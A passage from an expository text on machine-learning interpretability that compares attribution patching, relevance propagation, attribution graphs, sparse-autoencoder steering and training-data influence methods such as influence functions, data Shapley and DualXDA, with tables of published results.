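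Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Ben and Anna. The table shows how closely each correlated with activation patching in five of their eight models. AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | MLPs: AtP | MLPs: RelP | Attention: AtP | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: AtP | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
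| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. But neither method was reliable on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. The results also come from a single task, and we can't infer from them how well RelP would work on today's much larger models. RelP also requires the researcher to choose suitable propagation rules for each type of model, which attribution patching does not.

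Attribution patching can also drop components that matter only in combination. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) use it only to narrow down the network, then apply edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections the circuit needs. Their hybrid was 46% faster than the baseline methods, and its circuits were no less faithful. On the task with the two names, it kept the "S-inhibition" heads, which help the model avoid repeating the subject's name. Attribution patching alone removed these heads when it cut the network to a very small circuit.

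### From neurons to learned features

A circuit made of neurons can be hard to read because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a longer list a, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

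Here σ sets weak responses to zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the layer. These features are internal units, not parts of the input, and ideally each corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as hair or the city of Copenhagen.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used such features to find circuits for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects in Pythia-70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The circuits found with RelP were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which required ten steps along the path for each estimate.

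### How attribution graphs work

In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) map the computation behind a single output token. They replace the model's MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the MLPs compute. With the largest transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, they add the remaining errors back in as constants and fix the attention weights and the layers' scaling factors at their values on that prompt. The replacement's outputs then match the original's exactly.

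These steps make each feature's input, before its activation threshold, a linear function of the earlier features. The graph has an edge from a source feature to each later feature it feeds:

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight is the derivative of the target's input with respect to the source's activation, so each edge equals the source's activation times that derivative. The function is linear, so this attribution is exact and the edges into a feature add up to its input.

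The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it with a score they call influence. It is not influence in the sense of a rate of change:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
3. Multiply the shares along each path to the output, and add up the results for all paths.

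For example, suppose the output receives 6 from feature B and −2 from feature C, so their shares are ¾ and ¼. If B receives 4 from feature A and 1 from feature D, A's share of B is 0.8 and its score for the output is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. C scores 0.25 even though it lowered the output. If the matrix S contains all the shares, the scores for every pair of nodes are

S + S² + S³ + … = (I − S)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The score is thus built from attributions with their signs removed. It ranks the nodes that took part in the computation, but it doesn't show whether strengthening one would raise or lower the output.

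By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of this score, typically about a tenth of all nodes. In one example, lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55.

### Do interventions agree with the graphs?

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. On the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed and the rough size stayed the same, as expected from the graph. The new last digit, 8, is also the last digit of 9 + 9. However, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so they advise against reading much into the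 exact numbers.

The researchers describe their interventions as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. They measure this agreement as a correlation, not as a rate of successful predictions. For 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each later feature changed. The rank correlation between these effects and the graph scores was 0.72. The graph score also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did.

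The 0.72 is encouraging but weaker evidence than it seems. The interventions kept the attention weights fixed, as the graphs do, so they were almost bound to confirm direct edges. The test is informative mainly about whether effects carry on from one feature to the next as the graph predicts. The comparison also ignored signs, so it couldn't detect a feature that pushed another in the wrong direction.

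In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the version with substituted features. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and the differences grew over later layers.

The researchers also had some freedom in choosing the interventions for the case studies. They chose the range of layers where suppressing a group of features had the largest effect on the output. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero didn't change the answer enough. Results obtained this way support a graph's rough outline better than the sizes of its individual edges.

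### What an attribution graph leaves out

The graphs don't explain attention, because they take the attention weights as given. For example, when a text about visiting "Aunt Sally" reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended likewise leaves out how the model identified the right answer. Further investigation found three features that respond to correct answers, and interventions confirmed that they were crucial.

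Attribution also misses inactive features, because their activation is zero and activation times weight therefore gives them a contribution of zero. Yet these features can matter to an explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, other features suppress "can't answer" features when a question is about someone well known. Explaining why the model answers may require knowing that the "can't answer" features were off. Measuring influence could show that turning them on would change the answer.

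A different baseline would also work. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". With the Batkin prompt as the baseline, the difference in activation is no longer zero, so attribution patching can give these features a non-zero score.

Other researchers can follow the same procedure with *Circuit-Tracer*, a library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). The software computes a graph, displays it, and lets users test it by setting features to new values. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) uses attribution to find circuits more efficiently among the features of cross-layer transcoders.

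### Which features can steer a model?

People steer a model with a sparse autoencoder by raising a feature's activation while the model writes, hoping for more text about that feature's subject. They commonly choose the feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that this method often selects features that detect a subject but can't make the model write about it.

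They start by multiplying the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's last layer into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. They then calculate two scores:

- The input score is the fraction of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also on this list.
- The output score measures whether strengthening the feature makes the listed tokens more likely. They run the model on "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If this token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, its value is (1 − r/V) · p. The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without amplification.

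The output score is an influence over a large finite step. The input score is neither an influence nor an attribution, because it doesn't involve the model's output. An attribution would be a poor guide for this task. If the feature is inactive on "In my experience,", activation times gradient is zero, however much turning the feature on would change the text.

Arad and colleagues studied 100 random features from each layer of Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Few features scored highly on both.

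One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

The "primary" feature does influence the output, since the model wrote "school", as it might after the word "primary". Its output score is low because the score is based on "primary" and similar tokens. Its influence on the probability of "school" could be large. A feature with a low output score can therefore still affect the output, even though it doesn't promote its own listed tokens.

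Each steered text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the listed tokens without selection, and 1.1 to 1.4 when Arad and colleagues kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping the same number of features at random brought no significant gain. Part of the improvement comes from favouring later layers, whose features averaged about 0.8 tokens without further selection.

This test closely resembles the output score because both check whether amplifying a feature produces the same listed tokens. The steering benchmark AxBench is a more independent test. The table gives scores for Gemma2-9B at two layers, and higher scores are better.

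| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, as AxBench's authors reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the subject in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that selection improves steering by a factor of two to three, but they are comparing their results with AxBench's figures. Compared with their own unselected features, the improvement is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The averages for selected features also appear to leave out subjects whose features failed the threshold, while the average for prompting covers all subjects. Selecting features by influence does seem to help, but prompting still works about twice as well.

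Later work gives another reason not to rely on rankings. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several methods of selecting the top k features and steered with all k together. No method improved consistently as k increased, and beyond some point the results levelled off or got worse. The paper concludes that features with little or negative effect outweigh the useful ones as the set grows. Another possible cause is that features that work well separately interfere with one another when amplified together.

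### When is a single measure enough?

The usual approach is to pick candidates by attribution and then test them by intervention, which makes sense when there are too many units to test every one. Kramár and colleagues recommend calculating attribution-patching scores for all components and then applying activation patching from the highest score down. Testing the top thousand neurons in Chinchilla would take about a thousand extra runs per pair of prompts instead of 2.7 billion.

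These tests catch components that attribution wrongly ranks highly, but not important ones that it ranks too low to be tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components. Suppose attribution missed one component with a large effect. Each random half of the remainder has an even chance of including it, so the chance that ten random halves all miss it is 1 in 1,024. Its effect could still go unnoticed if other components in the same group cancel it.

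Intervention alone is enough when there are few units to test or each test takes little compute. A language model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has only 1,024 heads. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* switches off heads, measures how much worse the model does on a small set of reasoning problems, and uses the results to decide which weights to remove. With 20% of the weights removed, accuracy on a science test was up to 61% higher, in relative terms, than after pruning with Wanda. The output score for steering also takes little compute, since it needs only one run on a short prompt per feature.

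*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* presents a method that learns which units to switch off, from whole blocks down to single neurons, instead of testing each unit separately. The paper reports smaller circuits than earlier methods found.

Attribution alone can be enough for pruning, because people can judge the pruned model by its performance without checking each deleted unit. Less evidence supports relying on the gradient alone. The best example is the class detectors that Leino and colleagues built from the units with the most internal influence, but these were compared only with detectors built from activation levels.

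A successful intervention doesn't show that the chosen units are the only ones that could produce the effect. In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues used attribution to find rows whose deletion would make a model refuse harmful requests. Deleting them made models refuse requests involving hate and crime but still answer most harmless ones. Deleting the same number of random rows from the same layers did not work. However, relevance propagation and integrated gradients chose largely different rows, and deleting either set produced refusals. Either set would be enough to change the model's behaviour, but a researcher who wants to know how the model normally decides to refuse can't conclude that either set is the mechanism.

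## Does feature attribution compete with the influence of training examples?

Feature attribution and training-data influence mostly don't compete, because feature attribution shows which parts of an input produced a prediction, while training-data influence shows which training examples led the network to make it. They compete when someone wants to know whether a model relies on a shortcut, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Neither method has proved reliable at finding a shortcut that nobody suspected.

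### Leave-one-out retraining and influence functions

The most direct way to measure training-data influence is leave-one-out retraining. A researcher removes one training example, retrains the model, and records how much a prediction changes. Doing this for every example requires one extra training run per example, which is impractical for most neural networks.

In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted a tool from statistics, the influence function, to estimate the change without retraining. Suppose there are n training examples, and Lᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i when the network has parameters θ. Training finds the parameters with the lowest average loss. Now give example i a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

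(1/n) · Σⱼ Lⱼ(θ) + ε · Lᵢ(θ)

1. At the minimum, the gradient of this expression with respect to θ is zero.
2. If ε rises slightly, the parameters must move so that the gradient stays zero. This requires H · dθ/dε + ∇Lᵢ = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which shows how the gradient changes as the parameters move.
3. Solving for the movement gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ.
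4. By the chain rule, the quantity of interest f then changes at the rate

df/dε = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the parameters. An example therefore has a large effect if it pulls hard on the parameters, if the average loss allows them to move in that direction, and if the prediction depends on them. Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n, so f falls by about (1/n) · df/dε.

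The formula is a rate of change, like the influence of an input, except that we change an example's weight in training rather than a number in the input.

### Dividing a prediction among training examples

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, is an attribution. It is the Shapley value with training examples as the players, so the researcher must retrain the model after adding each example. Ghorbani and Zou used it to divide a model's performance on test data among them, but it can also divide a single prediction.

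Suppose a model predicts the delivery time of any parcel as the average of three past deliveries, which took 3, 6 and 9 days, so it predicts 6 days. The table gives each delivery's effect on this prediction, taking the prediction to be 0 before there is any data.

| Past delivery | Influence-function estimate of its effect | Actual leave-one-out effect | Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | −1 | −1.5 | −0.25 |
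| 6 days | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 days | 1 | 1.5 | 4.25 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The influence function underestimates the leave-one-out effects by a third because there are only three deliveries. With 1,000 deliveries, the error would be 0.1%. The difference between the first two columns of scores and the last is more important. Removing the 6-day delivery changes nothing, yet data Shapley assigns it 2 of the 6 days, because removing it would matter if some of the others were missing.

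Influence-function scores can't in general be shares of a prediction, because they add up to zero. They do so because the gradients of the individual losses add up to zero at the minimum of the average loss. Data Shapley differs from influence in that it averages an example's effect over smaller training sets as well as the full one, while the influence function measures the effect only at the full set. Attributions of inputs also depend on how far each input moves. Distance doesn't distinguish data Shapley from influence, because each example would move the same distance, from its present weight to zero, as each member did in the voting game.

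Data Shapley is far too slow for large networks, since n examples have 2ⁿ possible subsets. TracIn needs less computation and divides up a different total, the change in loss on the test input over the actual training run. Each training step on an example changes this loss slightly, and TracIn estimates these changes from gradients and adds them up for each example. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare TracIn with integrated gradients, because both accumulate small changes along a path. TracIn's path starts from the untrained network, which acts as the baseline.

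A rate of change can also poorly predict what happens when an example is removed. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe a linear model that should learn y = x₁ + x₂ from training data in which only one example has a non-zero x₂. Suppose that example is (0, 2), the penalty on large weights is 1, and the model makes a prediction at (0, 3).

- The model learns a weight of 0.8 for x₂ and predicts 2.4.
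- Bacha and George's decomposition credits the whole 2.4 to the one informative example, and removing that example would indeed lower the prediction to 0.
- The influence function estimates a fall of only 0.48.

The same levelling off happens here with an example's weight instead of an input. The model already fits the informative example fairly well, so slightly changing its weight has little effect.

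### Comparing the two on text

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, compared influence functions with gradient times input, a feature attribution method. They used BERT, an early transformer, on two tasks. In sentiment analysis, the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, and a few words often decide the answer. In natural language inference, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, which depends on how the words relate to each other. They trained each model on 10,000 examples and explained 50 sentiment predictions and 30 inference predictions.

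They first asked whether the most influential training examples also contained the most important word of the test input. Training examples with that word tended to have higher influence-function scores in sentiment analysis but lower scores in natural language inference.

They then removed one word from each test input and recalculated the ranking of training examples. The table shows how much of the top 0.1% of the ranking (ten examples) stayed the same.

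| Word removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the most positive attribution | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Word with the median attribution | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Word with the most negative attribution | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected that removing the word that most supported the prediction would change the influence ranking of training examples the most. This happened for sentiment analysis but not for natural language inference, so they conclude that feature attribution and influence agree on the first task but can give very different explanations on the second.

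I would draw a weaker conclusion from the inference results if we had only the table, because removing either extreme word changed the ranking much more than removing the median word did.

The attribution scores had identified words that mattered on both tasks, and only the signs of the scores were unexpected. The inference inputs also came from HANS, a dataset designed to make models that use shortcuts fail.

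One of those inputs shows what training examples can add. The model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The attribution highlighted single words, which reveals little about how the model handled the passive. The top-ranked training examples were unrelated to managers or secretaries, but each was a pair of sentences that shared many words. Han and colleagues suspected that the model was relying on shared words rather than grammar. A list of training examples can suggest such a hypothesis, but a person still has to notice the pattern and test the hypothesis.

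### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation on a task where the two do compete. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on the mark if adding the mark to other images moved more than 85% of them into the marked class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

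The table shows results for the tag on hand X-rays. Each score measures how similar two maps look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray, model relies on the tag: map against the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-ray, normal model: map against the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
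| Untagged X-ray: map from one model against map from the other | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass. All three methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but also to some extent when the model ignored it, so a user could wrongly conclude that the model was relying on the tag. The gradient and integrated gradients scored almost the same, so for features, this test gives little reason to prefer either influence or attribution. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

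The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. By their own scale, however, the two models' maps were only weakly similar for the gradient and integrated gradients. The conclusion is probably still right, because a user normally has only one of the two models and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight the tag.

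Influence functions did better in one respect. For an image that contained the mark, more of the top-ranked training examples also contained the mark if the model relied on it than if it did not. This held for all three marks, including the blur. But the user again had to know which image to examine.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

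| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with a shortcut, no warning | Model with a shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who received a warning and saw concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. These scores measure how much a class depends on an idea the researcher names in advance, such as "stripes". Participants who saw training examples gave every model a median rating of 3, so the examples seem to have made them more cautious without helping them tell the models apart. Participants who saw SmoothGrad did slightly better, giving the normal model a median of 4 and the faulty one a 3.

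*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favourable view of some explanations. It proposes a single test for all types of explanation in the same situation, where the user doesn't know the shortcut.

### Highlighting parts of training examples

A list of influential training examples leaves out which parts of them mattered, and feature attribution highlights part of an input without showing where the network learned to use it. Several researchers have combined the two methods. For text, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2022) retrieved the training examples that mattered most to a prediction and then highlighted words in them. They were looking for artefacts, patterns in a dataset that let a model guess the label without learning the task.

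Bacha and George extended the idea to images. They first compare the gradient of the loss on a training image with the gradient of the loss on the test image, both with respect to the network's parameters:

score = cosine of the angle between ∇L(training image) and ∇L(test image)

The first step is to score how closely the loss gradients for a training image and a second image align. If they point the same way, a small training step on the training image also reduces the loss on the second image. The next step is to calculate how fast this score changes with each pixel of the training image. Both steps measure responses to small changes, so the resulting map is closer to influence than to attribution.

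To check the maps, they trained a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs and set aside a tenth of the training images. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 set-aside images with the highest scores. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each, took one more training step on the result, and measured the change in the test image's loss, where a more negative change is better. As a control, they repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen pixels.

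| Pixels kept | Change in loss, highest-scoring pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The chosen pixels clearly beat the random ones up to 60%, so the maps contain information. But keeping the top 30% helped less than keeping the top 10%, and neither came close to the whole image. The masked images may have been too unnatural, as in the removal tests on inputs. Bacha and George describe this check as retraining, but a single step on an image the network hadn't seen is a much weaker test, because it shows what the network would learn next rather than where it learned what it already knows.

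They give two examples of debugging. In the first, a network mistook a sheep for a dog. The two training images that did most to cause the error showed a dalmatian and a dog with a sheep, and the maps highlighted the dogs. In the second, they put a red square on every training image of a sheep but not on those of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a feature-attribution method for images, highlighted the sheep in one such test image, which didn't explain the error, but the maps of the training images highlighted the square.

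The second example shows a real advantage, because an explanation limited to the test image can't show that something is missing from it. But the comparison is a little unfair, because Grad-CAM might also have highlighted the square if Bacha and George had applied it to the training images, as the gradient highlighted the tag in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. The training-data scores add a way to choose which training images to look at.

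### DualXDA

Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025), in *DualXDA*, use attribution for both steps. They replace the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to score each training example's true class above the others by a fixed margin. The weights of such a classifier are a weighted sum of the training examples' activations. If hᵢ is the list of activations for training example i and h is the list for the test input, the score for a class is

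Σᵢ λᵢ · (hᵢ · h)

Each term is one training example's share of the score, and the shares sum exactly to the output of the new last layer. Many of the λᵢ are zero, so the explanation involves fewer examples. Layer-wise relevance propagation then divides each share among the pixels of the test image and, separately, among the pixels of the corresponding training image.

In one case, the network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, but relevance propagation showed that the eyes and snout counted against "wolf". The training examples that counted most against "wolf" were foxes, and the maps traced their negative contributions to the eyes and snout. The network had apparently learned to associate that kind of face more with foxes. Feature attribution alone revealed the odd result, but explaining it also required the influence of the training examples.

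A test on a handwritten 2 was less decisive. Three of the digit's top five training examples had a similar upper arc. When Yolcu and colleagues erased the arc from the 2, the shares of those three fell by about 67% and the shares of the other two by about 51%. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is modest and comes from a single digit.

They also state a theorem that would make influence and attribution equal here. According to the theorem, an example's share equals the rate at which the output falls as the example's weight is reduced, unless that example lies exactly on the margin. The condition is too weak, because the two can also differ when another example lies on the margin. Take a two-class problem with a single weight w and two training examples of the same class, with inputs 1 and ½. Training minimises

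½w² + max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 − w/2)

The minimum is at w = 1, where the first example lies on the margin and the second falls short of it. Each contributes ½ to w. But if we slightly reduce the second example's weight, w stays at 1 because the first example's contribution grows to compensate. The second example's training-data influence is therefore zero, even though its share of w is ½.

The method's main advantage is speed. For a network that recognises 50 kinds of animal, the original influence functions took 35 minutes per test image, even when Yolcu and colleagues applied them only to the last layer. Their own method took at most 4 milliseconds. Across seven quality tests, its average rank among nine methods was fourth, second and first on three image datasets.

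In exchange for this speed, the method explains only the new last layer and takes the activations below it as given. If a training example mattered because it helped the lower layers learn to detect fur, its share doesn't include that contribution.

### Shared techniques

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat feature attribution, data attribution and component attribution (scoring a model's internal units) as one field. They point out that all three use the same techniques: changing or removing something, calculating gradients, and fitting a linear approximation. For example, the Shapley value has versions for features, neurons and training examples, and the Banzhaf index has a version for data. They suggest that methods from one area could fill gaps in another.

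One objection Zhang and colleagues discuss is that the three areas have different goals and have done well separately. For example, methods for training examples are compared with other ways of selecting data, while methods for internal units are compared with other ways of pruning. Zhang and colleagues accept that such comparisons are easier within each area, but think this doesn't rule out learning from the other areas. Another objection is that their three techniques leave out some methods, such as sparse autoencoders. They concede this and reply that most of the main methods fit.

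Their argument about techniques is convincing, but calling everything "attribution" hides the distinction that matters most here. It runs through all three areas:

| What the score measures | Input features | Internal units | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a small change | Gradient | Internal influence | Influence function |
| Effect of removal | Ablation | Ablation | Leave-one-out retraining |
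| Share of a total | Integrated gradients, Shapley value | Conductance | Data Shapley, TracIn |

Choosing between features and training examples therefore doesn't settle the choice between influence and attribution. Someone who looks at training examples still has to choose whether to estimate the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, estimate the effect of removing it, or divide credit among the examples.

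### Outliers and mislabelled examples

Influence functions often return the same few unusual training examples for many different predictions. An example that the network fits badly has a large gradient, so under the influence formula it has a large effect on the parameters and therefore on almost every prediction.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) proposed a correction called RelatIF, which divides an example's score by the size of the overall change the example makes to the parameters. If we ignore the Hessian and give the test input's gradient a length of 1, an outlier with a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with the test gradient scores 10 × 0.2 = 2. A typical example with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9, so the influence function ranks the outlier first. Dividing by the gradient lengths changes the scores to 0.2 and 0.9, which puts the typical example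 first. When we ignore the Hessian, RelatIF gives the same ranking as the cosine that Bacha and George use.

The correction helps someone who wants to understand one prediction, but it removes the gradient's size, which someone cleaning a dataset needs. A mislabelled example usually has a large gradient, because the other examples pull the network towards the correct label. Researchers look for such examples by calculating each one's effect on its own loss. Yolcu and colleagues note that the cosine method can't rank examples this way, because the cosine of a gradient with itself is always 1. Most of the other methods they tested found mislabelled animal photographs reasonably well.

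Feature attribution can show that a network relies on the wrong part of an image, but it doesn't identify which training labels need correcting.

### How far to trust influence functions in deep networks

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2020 that influence functions were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

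Koh and Liang had already suggested a partial remedy, replacing H with H + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is large enough to make the curvature positive in every direction. Han and colleagues used this version and tested it on BERT by removing a tenth of the training examples, retraining the model with five random starts, and measuring its confidence in its original predictions.

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, sentiment | Change in confidence, inference |
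|---|---|---|
| Those that most support the prediction | −6.0% | −11.6% |
| Those that most oppose it | +0.2% | +2.0% |
| Those with scores near zero | −1.3% | +1.0% |
| Random | −1.7% | +0.1% |

The examples with the highest scores clearly mattered. This supports using the method to find groups of important examples, but each group contained 1,000 examples, so the result is only weak evidence about the accuracy of any single score. For sentiment, the effect of removing the opposing examples was also within the margin of error.

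Another reply is that leave-one-out retraining is the wrong standard. Bae and colleagues (2022) argued that, in deep networks, influence functions better approximate how the trained network would change if we reduced an example's weight while keeping the network close to its present state. Wei and colleagues (2024) likewise prefer to estimate the effect of further training. This makes the scores easier to defend but changes what they measure. An auditor who wants to know whether a model would have behaved differently without a certain document needs to know the effect of retraining from scratch.

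Even retraining without an example gives only a noisy measure of its influence, because a different random start can change a prediction more than removing the example does. Some researchers therefore retrain on many random halves of the data and test whether influence scores predict the retrained models' predictions. This is practical for small image classifiers but not for the largest language models.

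### Tracing a language model's output to its sources

If a language model prints what looks like someone's home address, an auditor will want to know where it came from. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this as a reason to trace predictions back to training data, so that the model's owner can remove private information. Feature attribution could show which words of the prompt triggered the address, which might help block similar prompts, but it wouldn't find the training document the address came from.

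Leave-one-out retraining could miss it too. If 20 web pages contain the address, removing one would barely change the output because the other 19 remain, so each page would score near zero. An auditor who removed only high-scoring pages would leave the address in the data. Data Shapley would be more useful here because it would share the credit among the 20 pages. For an exact address, a text search would be quicker than either method. Training-data influence is more useful for behaviour that no single phrase reveals, such as a tendency to flatter the user.

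The calculations now take less compute. Grosse and colleagues (2023), cited by Zhang and colleagues, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and could score individual tokens in the training text. Hu et al. (2025), in *GraSS*, compress the gradients for each training example and report processing up to 165% faster than the best earlier methods on models with billions of parameters. For image generators, *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) trains a search system to imitate a slow attribution method, which can then find the relevant training images without running the slow method for each query.

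These advances reduce the computation needed for the scores, but they don't show that the scores are right. Hu et al. measure how well their shortcut preserves the results of the slower calculation, so any error in that calculation carries over. Yolcu and colleagues hope to use DualXDA on language models, but so far they have measured its speed only on image classifiers, the largest of which had about 26 million parameters.

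### Explaining one decision to a user

A person affected by a decision usually needs an explanation of their own case. If a lender told the refused applicant from the earlier example which past borrowers most affected her score, she would learn nothing about her credit card, and the lender might reveal other people's finances. Feature attribution at least describes facts about her that she can check. Training examples would help her mainly if she wanted to challenge the model itself, for instance because it had learned from records with errors.

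Examples can work better than feature attributions when a user can judge them at a glance, as with photographs. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in which feature attributions helped people no more than showing them the most similar training images. Finding similar images takes far less computation than calculating an influence function, but similarity alone doesn't show that those images affected the prediction.
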